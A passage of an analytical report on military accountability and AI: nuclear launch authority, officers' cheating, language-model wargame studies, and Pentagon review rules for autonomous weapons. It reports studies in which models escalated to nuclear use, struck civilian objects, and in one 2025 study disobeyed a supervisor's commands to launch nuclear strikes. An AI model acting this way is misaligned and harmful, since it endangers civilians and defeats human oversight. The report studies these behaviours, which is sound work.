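Wilson's superiors and subordinates then had to decide how to punish people for a scandal they attributed partly to fear of punishment. The commander of the missile force relieved nine officers, and the wing commander, who had been in line for promotion to brigadier general, resigned. None of them had cheated. *9 Air Force Commanders Fired for Cheating Scandal* (ABC News, 2014) reported that they lost their posts mainly for not knowing about the cheating. Their successors had a strong reason to find out what their crews were doing, though the crews had an equally strong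 reason not to tell them. The Observer-Reporter noted that nobody outside the wing was punished, although the report found fault much further up the chain of command.

Wilson said that investigators had found no cheating at the other missile bases. He had asked every crew member for potentially disqualifying information, but disclosing it could have ended a career, so the lack of confessions is weak evidence that no one cheated. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015), Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel also learned of cheating in the Navy's nuclear programme and ordered two broader reviews.

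The more promising changes reduced the incentive to hide weaknesses. The Air Force put less weight on classroom scores and more on how crews performed in the field, and it interviewed 835 people about what was wrong. Such changes may not last. Retired General Larry Welch, who led one of Hagel's reviews, had told senators after Minot that his task force had been finding nuclear deficiencies since 1992, and that the military had corrected them each time but the corrections had not lasted.

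### The president and Major Hering

None of these controls applies to the person who can order a nuclear war. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) explains that American doctrine gives the president authority over nuclear operations. The president may consult advisers but does not need anyone's agreement, including that of the defence secretary or Congress. Officers check codes to confirm that an order comes from the president, then pass it on. This check does not test whether the order is wise or the president is sane.

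In 1973, Major Harold Hering, a Vietnam veteran training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know this. It took him off the course, and in 1975 a board recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership.

The case for that position is serious. A crew underground cannot see what the president sees, and an enemy might be tempted to attack if it thought American crews would debate their orders. But Hering had asked what check existed, which is different from refusing to launch. The Air Force could have told him about a check, if one existed, without giving every crew a veto. It expected airmen to report any doubt about a colleague's reliability, yet it ended Hering's career because he asked the same question about the commander-in-chief.

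Officers must refuse a clearly unlawful order, including one from the president. Kehler, by then retired, told senators in 2017 that the military could refuse an illegal nuclear order. When they asked what would happen next, he said he did not know exactly. In August 1974, during President Nixon's last days in office, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, who had no legal power to veto a presidential order, reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House.

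### What would still matter after a nuclear war

| Constraint | When it works | Does it bind the president? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening and certification | Before a person starts the work | No |
| Two-person rule | At the moment of action | No |
| Confirmation by a second kind of sensor | Before a response to a warning | Only if the president chooses to wait |
| Refusal of an unlawful order | Between the order and the launch | Yes, if officers recognise it as unlawful in time |
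| Relief, discharge or trial | Afterwards | No, apart from trial after leaving office, within limits |
| Impeachment or losing an election | Afterwards | Yes |

The threat of a penalty can influence a decision only if the person expects someone to be around to impose it. An airman who skips a checklist can realistically expect that, but after a large nuclear war there might be no Congress to impeach a president and no court to try anyone. A president would then be almost as hard to punish as a computer program, so the most important checks are those before the launch.

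Richard Betts, a political scientist, and Matthew Waxman, a law professor, have proposed one such check. Before a first use of nuclear weapons, the defence secretary would have to certify that the order was valid and the attorney general that it was legal. This would extend something like the two-person rule to the top of the chain of command. The check would be much harder to apply when missiles seemed to be on their way and the president had only minutes to decide, which is also when a false alarm is most dangerous.

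The same difficulty affects promises to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions. Shanahan quotes the head of US Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, as saying in 2025 that AI "will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Accountability in Bovens's sense, where a forum can question and punish the decision-maker, adds very little to that assurance when a president is deciding on a nuclear launch. A person still has reasons for restraint that current software lacks, such as fear for his own life and family, or Petrov's thought that the people on the other side probably did not want war either. But no procedure made Petrov think of those people or guarantees that a president will.

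## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Real nuclear alarms like Petrov's are too rare to show how people usually behave in them, so strategists study nuclear crises through wargames. Researchers have recently also used large language models as players. These programs, which include those behind ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text and generate more of it. A model has no career or life to lose, so any restraint it shows in a crisis must come from something other than fear of punishment.

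### How the games work

A program sends the model a written briefing that sets out which country it leads, what the crisis is about, what forces each side has and what actions the model may take. These usually range from diplomatic protests to nuclear strikes. The model generates a choice and some reasons. The program then works out the consequences, adds them to the next briefing and prompts the model again. In these studies, a model "chose" to attack if it generated text naming that option.

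Researchers compare games by ranking the actions on an escalation scale. The idea goes back to the American strategist Herman Kahn, who in 1965 described a ladder of 44 rungs from a minor dispute to all-out nuclear war.

### Early results

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models run invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons, according to *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), a summary by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. A position paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalation and that violent or nuclear actions were rare.

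*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a two-move game about a conflict between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. Their differences on the rest depended on the model and on whether the researchers had it write out a discussion among the players or simply state what the team would do. The discussions contained little real exchange, and the models failed to reflect the players' different backgrounds.

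### Payne's tournament

The best-known study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in games where each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from its announced intention.

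Nine of the 21 games had only a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12, 15 or 20 turns, when the side holding more territory won. A side could also win early by gaining enough territory. The models chose among 30 actions without seeing the value Payne had given each action. The ten actions with the highest values were nuclear.

| Value | Action | Nuclear attack on the opponent? |
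|---|---|---|
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration | No |
| 175 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward | No |
| 250 | Set off a test or a remote explosion | No |
| 350 | Target the opponent's forces and demand withdrawal | No |
| 450 | Make a tactical strike on a military target | Yes |
| 575 | Attack a military base in the opponent's homeland | Yes |
| 725 | Make several tactical strikes | Yes |
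| 850 | Target major cities and demand surrender | No |
| 950 | Prepare a strategic strike as a last warning | No |
| 1000 | Attack the capital and population centres | Yes |

News reports such as Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) said that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. That figure counts the 20 of 21 games in which at least one side reached 450 or higher on the scale. The exception was GPT-5.2 playing itself. But the 450 threshold also seems to include the threats at 850 and 950, which rank above a tactical strike although they harm nobody. Payne mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a weapon. If these were three separate games in which nobody attacked later, 17 of the 21 games, or 81 percent, would have included a nuclear attack.

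In the study, 95 is also the percentage of games in which both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. This fits the headline of King's College London's own statement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026).

Eight of the 30 actions available to the models were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. After a nuclear move of any kind, including threats, the opponent de-escalated 25 percent of the time. For moves at 450 or above, Payne's text gives 18 percent, but a table in the same paper gives 4 of 28 cases, or 14 percent.

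| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached 450 or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached 1000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

GPT-5.2's behavior differed most between the two kinds of game. It reached 450 in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Payne concludes that a model can look safe until it faces certain defeat by a fixed date. However, the games with deadlines also had different stories, including an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

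### Did the rules cause the escalation?

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and territory decided who won. Threats against cities gained little territory until someone had used a tactical weapon. Every game had a winner, even when one side had attacked the other's population centres. The briefings also described defeat as a catastrophe, and one said that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". Payne finds it puzzling that no model made a concession, and suggests that training or a concern for reputation might explain it. A simpler explanation is that under these rules a side that made concessions was likely to lose.

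The program also caused accidents. When a model made a nuclear move, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with a move one to three steps higher. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In those two games, GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 and 725. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne still counts these as the model's behaviour in his totals. Payne explains the accidents, but he also writes that GPT "proved willing" to reach 1000, which it did not choose.

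A small experiment supports the view that a game's design affects whether models escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, describe games in which language models played two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. The models avoided war when they set their own aims, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When that side was also told to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. League and Dawson ran only a few games of each kind. Their models also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they cannot tell which difference from Payne's design was decisive.

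*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) puts more weight on the models' training data. Strategists have published a great deal about threats and resolve but little about how to accept defeat. This is compatible with League and Dawson's explanation, since a model's objective could lead it to try to win using methods from the strategic literature.

Payne's best reply is that the models played very differently under the same rules, so the rules did not dictate what they did. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond 125, while a game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But these results do not show how often the models would have escalated under rules that penalized both sides for nuclear war. Payne also had no human players, so his results do not show that models are more aggressive than people would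 be in the same game. League and Dawson point out that wargames strongly bias human players towards action too.

### Newer models and legal limits

In the largest later test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, single multiple-choice questions about what a state should do, rather than rerunning Payne's game. The study comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that also builds language-model systems for the Pentagon.

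In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended actual use most often, at 1.9 percent, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

These rates are far lower than Payne's 95 percent partly because Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers, while Payne counted whole games. An average game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 decisions. If each decision independently had a 1.9 percent chance of being a nuclear attack, about 45 percent of games would include at least one. Payne's rules and each side's reactions to the other's escalation could explain much of the remaining difference.

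Small changes to the question also affected the answers. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three models. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that some models recommended a strike far less often when made to reason in Japanese instead of English. A safety test in English with one set of countries may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model would behave in another language or with other countries.

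*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether models stay within legal limits on targeting. In 90 simulated conflicts, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all attacked civilian objects, which the law of armed conflict forbids. Drinkall's measure of expected civilian casualties per action also rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90. Drinkall did not test versions adapted for military use, and developers have since released newer models, so these figures should not guide purchases today. But he is right that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. An official who buys one can reasonably be asked to justify that choice.

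### Training is not the same as fear of punishment

An officer may hold fire because he expects a court-martial, but a model's restraint can come from training that ended before the crisis began. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a model's answers and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This does not require the model to expect a penalty.

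There is some evidence that such training makes models more cautious. According to Stanford HAI, the most escalatory model in Rivera's experiment was the only one that had not had it. Payne thinks it explains GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline, although he has no access to OpenAI's training methods. (Panda and Reddie describe him as blaming this training for escalation, nearly the opposite of his argument.) The two pieces of evidence are consistent but weak, since one rests on a single model and the other is a plausible guess.

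Training and the prospect of punishment can fail in different ways. An officer who knows he may face an inquiry can take that into account even in a situation nobody planned for. A trained habit may not carry over to circumstances unlike those in training, and GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines may be an example. But the prospect of punishment no longer restrains a president who expects nobody to survive to punish him, and a well-trained habit might then be more dependable than his character.

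None of these studies varied the consequences the decision-maker would face for using nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues varied the threat to the state, but not to the person deciding. Payne's briefings mentioned personal consequences only for losing. In one scenario, defeat meant "imprisonment or execution of your leadership", but no scenario mentioned a court or inquiry that might examine a nuclear attack. Captain Rogers was in a similar position after the attack on the Stark, when holding fire seemed to carry the greater personal risk.

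*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2025 study of 12 models that comes closest to testing oversight. In its simulations, models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. This is good evidence that an instruction alone may not restrain a model, but it does not show whether the prospect of a later review would.

Comparisons between language models and human players cannot establish how much accountability matters, because the experts in Lamparth's game could not lose their jobs over a simulated attack. They might have cared what their colleagues thought of them, but otherwise they had as little at stake as the models.

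League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with a single model to separate the effect of objectives from that of fixed lists of moves. Researchers could easily also tell half the players that a court would examine any use of nuclear weapons. If those players became more cautious, they might only be reproducing a pattern from their training texts, which include many officials who become careful when they face an inquiry. A model could do this without having anything to lose, so its caution would not show that it feared the court. An army might still find the warning useful, but anyone who can edit the briefing could delete it, whereas an officer remains liable even if his briefing doesn't mention the law.

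### When a model only advises

Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The models are more likely to help staff prepare options. Drinkall lists several American contracts for this kind of work, including Thunderforge, a project to use language models for planning and wargaming at the US military commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. A game in which the model plays the head of state represents that work poorly, and the single questions that Jensen and colleagues asked come closer to it.

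In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026), who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accepts the 95 percent figure and opposes letting AI choose military action. But he wants models to predict how an enemy would respond to an attack. He imagines a model estimating a 10 percent chance that China would destroy the American base on Guam with a nuclear weapon. He argues that if models predict better than people, it would be irresponsible not to use them.

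League and Dawson note that there has never been a nuclear war from which to learn how leaders decide at that level of conflict. A commander could later cite the 10 percent estimate to defend his decision, and without that evidence an inquiry would have no good way to show whether the estimate had been sound.

An inquiry could put the same question to the model again, which it cannot do with a general. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. A recommendation to threaten nuclear war might therefore depend partly on chance. The model's stated reasons may not help much either. Payne collected about 780,000 words of them and acknowledges that they could be rationalisations after the fact. Investigators would learn more by asking the staff who used the model how they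 worded the question and whether they asked it more than once before taking the answer to their commander.

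## How the Pentagon reviews, tests and withdraws AI systems

Because the Pentagon cannot discipline an automated system, it relies on officials who review the system before the military uses it, testers who measure how often it fails, and commanders who can stop using it. Unlike discipline, most of this work happens before the system harms anyone. In 2026 the Trump administration tried to speed up the reviews, and a Senate committee tried to write them into law.

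### Who approves an autonomous weapon

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 version is longer than the 2012 original but added no major new limits.

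The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. The vagueness is practical, because no single rule about human approval would suit both a crew defending a ship against missiles, who have seconds to act, and planners choosing buildings to bomb, who may have weeks. But an investigator would struggle to show that a designer had fallen short of an undefined level. The requirement also concerns only what the design allows, so an officer whose weapon gave him an hour to examine each target could still spend 20 seconds on it. A separate clause requires anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon to use appropriate care and obey the law of war.

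Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The head of research and engineering joins them for the early review, and the head of acquisition for the later one. In both reviews, they must verify that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that it will operate within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or request instructions if it can't. Before it reaches troops, they must also verify that operators can understand its limits, that engineers can reprogram it quickly, and that someone is monitoring changes in its surroundings and data.

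If the munitions in the farming district had been American, an investigator would have known which officials to ask about the 2 percent error rate. Sending the munitions to a place very different from those the officials had considered would have required a new review. But the directive sets no maximum error rate, so the officials could have accepted 2 percent without breaking any rule.

Many weapons do not need senior review at all.

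| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Attacks only targets that an operator has selected | No |
| Defends bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, under an operator's supervision | No, if it targets only equipment |
| Defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels, under an operator's supervision | No, if it targets only equipment |
| Uses non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment | No |
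| Any other autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |

Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify for the exemption for defending bases. The case for that exemption is that a slower response would not stop a missile attack and that a person can intervene, though in 2003 the tactical director did not intervene. The armed services must still test exempt weapons, train their operators and record why the exemption applies.

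The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review, so the weapon should still undergo both. The directive sets no deadline for the missed review.

The directive also contains no procedure for withdrawing an approval. Operators must be able to switch a weapon off, and the service that owns it must watch for changes that call for new tests. But the directive does not specify who must suspend a weapon after a wrongful attack, or on what evidence. Commanders can suspend it on their own authority, though they may be the people who most want to keep using it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability and other problems. That criticism seems fair with regard to what should happen after an accident.

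### Software that recommends targets

The directive applies only to weapon systems. It covers functions such as ranking targets when they are part of a weapon system, but separate software such as Maven, which American planners used in Iran, seems to fall outside it. The directive may therefore require some of the Pentagon's most senior officials to approve a small armed drone that picks its own targets, but not a program that proposes a thousand targets for bombers and missiles.

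CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That would help in a case like Minab, because senior officials would have had to verify that someone was monitoring the system's input data. Extending their review to all military AI would be impractical. Pentagon officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. A rule covering only software that recommends people or places to attack would be much easier to apply.

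Planners who use such software also follow the military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, which guides how staffs choose, check and approve targets. Joint doctrine is authoritative, but commanders may depart from it when they judge circumstances exceptional, so it is a weaker basis for discipline than a direct order or a rule of engagement.

### A new directive, apparently overdue

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which requires the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm that advises contractors, thought the update might radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published an article recommending that it include tighter definitions.

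The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version of the directive by early December. It may have missed the deadline or issued the new version without releasing it. Outsiders can criticise the current exemptions only because the 2023 text is public, so releasing the new version matters.

NSPM-11's section on accountability covers censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy. Commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting those obligations. The section does not mention attacks on the wrong people. Other rules still make commanders answer for such attacks, and elsewhere the memorandum requires AI systems to operate in accordance with the law. Even so, the omission is striking in an order meant to speed up the use of AI in war. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*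 (2026) calls the memorandum's promises on constitutional rights "lip service". Like most presidential memoranda, NSPM-11 gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

### The Senate committee's bill

The defence secretary can rewrite the directive that requires these reviews, and his deputy can waive parts of it. Congress could make the reviews more durable by putting them into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June, would do that, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems, and a separate clause concerns the launch of nuclear weapons.

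The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds detail. Systems would have to let people supervise them, stop them and take manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic they used to select targets. The Pentagon would set up an incident repository, a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

Records of near misses may be the most useful part of the repository. Before the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot computer may have misclassified other friendly aircraft without anyone firing. A record of any such errors would have given the Army a reason to change the classification criteria before anyone died. But the repository would depend on operators reporting events that embarrass their own units, and the missile officers at Malmstrom showed that people readily hide mistakes when they fear for their careers. Automatic recordings would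 help because they do not rely on people to report their own mistakes.

The draft would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Like "appropriate levels of human judgment", this is a requirement about how the military designs and uses systems, though it sounds stronger. It does not specify who must explain a wrongful attack or which body will question that person.

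Australia's approach is more specific because it requires a named Accountable Officer. An inquiry can begin by questioning that officer instead of spending months working out which office was responsible. The officer also knows beforehand to expect questions, and the experiments on accountability suggest that accountability does the most good when people know about it in advance. But the requirement is useful only if the officer can delay or reject the system, and the military could name someone too junior to do either.

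In early December, Congress had still not settled the final bill. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that a related provision to create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems appeared only in the Senate committee's version. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about whether the bill would support such a command. The rules on records and human responsibility could survive without the command, so this is weak evidence about whether they will.

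Those rules may return even if the final bill omits them. They largely follow a proposal by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

The Pentagon is going ahead with its plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to have working by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes officials as writing that if Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

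### What GAO found in ten projects

On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published its review of the Pentagon's policy on "responsible AI". The policy covers more than weapons and rests on six tenets from a 2021 memorandum, on topics including oversight, testing and monitoring. GAO surveyed officials from ten parts of the department about one project each. The projects included tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance and help commanders with tactical decisions.

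Most of the officials questioned had taken at least initial steps to apply the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* and Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) report some of their other answers.

| Answer | Officials out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment | 6 |
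| The project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment | 3 |
| Sharing resources and good practice would help them apply the tenets | 6 |

The six teams that had found risks may well be the better managed ones, since every targeting tool carries some risk and a team has to look for it. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because officials will not know when to withdraw a system if nobody monitors it in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, though, and an official who does not yet know about monitoring may still arrange it. GAO chose the ten projects, so the figures cannot be generalized to all 378.

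An official who ignored the tenets would not necessarily have broken a rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from "a memo" and not a department instruction. Investigators at Kunduz could compare the crew's conduct with binding rules of engagement. An inquiry into how a team developed a targeting tool would have fewer binding rules to compare the team's work with.

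The Responsible AI Division, the office meant to help these teams, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while their parent organisation, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, was being reorganised. A working council that was supposed to solve shared problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. As of April 2026, the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. Representative Don Bacon complained at a 2025 hearing that the department "often struggles with too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

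The reorganisation also moved the AI office lower in the Pentagon hierarchy. Its head used to report to the deputy secretary of defense but since August 2025 has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering. He may supervise the office well, but the people who monitor military AI now have to take their doubts first to an official with a strong interest in getting new technology to the troops.

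GAO recommended that the AI office give the council a written charter and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. It had done neither by 22 October, but only eight days had passed. The political direction is a better reason to expect little progress. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in a speech at SpaceX that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He has a point if delay lets an enemy gain a decisive advantage. But the AI office is supposed to help the department adopt AI faster, so filling its seven empty posts would serve his aim too.

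### Fewer people to test more weapons

Congress created the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, in 1983 to judge, independently of the services, whether weapons worked in realistic conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, the office sets testing standards for autonomous weapons and evaluates those it oversees. The Senate committee's bill would give it more of this work. The administration's 2027 budget request, which Congress need not accept, would cut the office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

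The office had already lost staff. In 2025 it was responsible for overseeing 173 weapons programmes, and GAO found in June 2026 that the cuts had limited its capacity to do so, according to Legis1. Some employees feared that weapons would reach troops with unresolved problems. They had an obvious interest in opposing the cuts, but their concern is plausible. After the Patriot losses, the office called for tests with realistic numbers of friendly aircraft, and an army that wants its new system soon has little reason to request the test most likely to delay it.

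The Senate's version of the autonomous systems command would also have the authority to run its own operational tests. The command would know its weapons well, and soldiers who will rely on a weapon want it to work. But its leaders would be judging systems whose success justifies their budget. Central Command's control of the Minab inquiry shows how awkward this arrangement can become after something goes wrong.

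### What a supplier may forbid

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, disagreed over how the military could use them. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current models were too unreliable for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. GAO notes that a Pentagon strategy issued in January had already called for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

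The Pentagon's case is partly about accountability. Officers answer to elected leaders for how they fight, while a company's executives answer mainly to its owners and investors. If executives could veto lawful operations, they would hold military power without being accountable to the public. The reply is that a manufacturer usually knows its product's limits best, and that declining to sell it for a dangerous purpose is different from commanding troops. Both arguments have merit. A contract restriction leaves the military free to buy from someone else, and investigators can use it as evidence that the supplier had warned about a particular use.

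A company could use a remote switch to disable a system in the middle of a battle. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule is reasonable, and it also helps investigators, who need to examine the version of the software that was running at the time of a strike.

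The memorandum requires agency heads, as far as the law permits, to terminate contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, for example by trying to restrict the military's use of their products. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, which they must report to two of the president's advisers.

It is less clear what a company risks if its product is faulty. The same policies require systems to be reliable, so an agency could arguably use the termination rule against a supplier whose software kept failing, and ordinary contract law offers remedies too. But NSPM-11 assigns testing to the government and does not expressly require a supplier to report dangerous faults it discovers later. Victims are also unlikely to be able to hold a company liable, since the Iran Air ruling protects manufacturers from suits over combat.

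Once only the government can decide whether a system keeps running, the government should be accountable for leaving it on. It can do that properly only if the supplier tells it about faults. Contracts could require suppliers to keep evidence of serious defects and report them promptly to an official with the power to suspend the system. The supplier could not shut the system down itself, but it would still bear some responsibility for whether the system was stopped.

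### How the substitutes compare with discipline

Each means of holding an officer to account has a rough technical counterpart.

| For an officer | For an automated system | Where the substitute works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation to a superior or inquiry | Logs and repeated trials | Reconstructing what the system received and produced | Justifying the decision to use it |
| Discipline or relief of command | Suspension or withdrawal | Stopping every copy from repeating an error | Making anyone bear a cost |
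| Promotion record | Test record | Measuring performance in conditions like the tests | New conditions and very rare errors |
| Fear of a penalty | Retraining | Correcting a fault that engineers have found | Encouraging care before anyone has found the fault |

Logs are better evidence than an officer's memory, as the Vincennes recordings showed. Investigators can also rerun software with one detail changed, which they cannot do with an officer. For example, they can remove the pipes from the image of the family's truck and see whether the software still classifies the truck as a launcher. This works only if someone has kept the right version of the software and its data. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that new Pentagon rules set a similar requirement for programmers, who must keep records of the AI models and versions they use and remain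 fully accountable for code that AI has written.

A complete log can record a bad decision without showing why anyone thought it was acceptable. At Minab, only the people who trusted the old entry could explain why they did.

**Withdrawal.** In one respect, withdrawing a faulty version of a program protects civilians better than relieving an officer of command, because it can remove the fault from every unit at once. Relieving an officer removes only one person, whose successor may have had the same training and picked up the same habits.

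An army can replace a colonel within days, but withdrawing its only defence against missiles may leave thousands of troops exposed. Commanders kept Patriot in service in 2003, and their quick fix contributed to the next loss. The directive's rule that engineers must be able to correct a weapon quickly is valuable because it gives commanders an alternative to keeping a dangerous system or having none. Withdrawal can also penalise the people who bought or approved the system, but only if the failure counts against their budgets or careers.

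Testers can put an AI system through the same decision thousands of times, and few officers could supply comparable evidence of their own judgment. To show with 95 percent confidence that the system's error rate is below 2 percent, testers need about 149 independent trials without an error, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. A promotion board judges an officer on a modest number of reports, written mostly by superiors who never saw him make a decision like the one he will face in war.

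Rare errors are much harder to rule out. If a Patriot battery's computer had misclassified one in 10,000 of the 41,000 coalition sorties in 2003, it would have made about four errors. Testers would need roughly 30,000 trials without an error to show that the rate was below one in 10,000. Simulation makes that many trials practical, but it has to include the situation that causes the error, such as a descending jet with a dead transponder.

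*US keen to establish Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027* (Report, 2026) says the Pentagon plans to use results from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which autonomous systems to expand and which to abandon. Combat is the most realistic of these tests, but mistakes in combat kill people. If evaluators count the targets destroyed but seldom investigate who was killed, a system that attacks civilians could still have an excellent record.

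**Retraining.** Engineers can correct a fault in every copy of a program, whereas punishing an officer may only teach his colleagues to be more discreet. Corrections can introduce new faults, so the directive requires new tests to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. Retraining also depends on people reporting what went wrong. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) urged agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases. Pentagon policy did not require staff to do this.

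Deterrence can work earlier than retraining, because an officer who expects to be questioned may catch a mistake that nobody has made before. Engineers can't retrain a system to avoid a fault until they know about it or can imagine it. For faults nobody has foreseen, the military has to rely on the caution of the people who approve, test and use the system, and on whether they expect to answer for the result.

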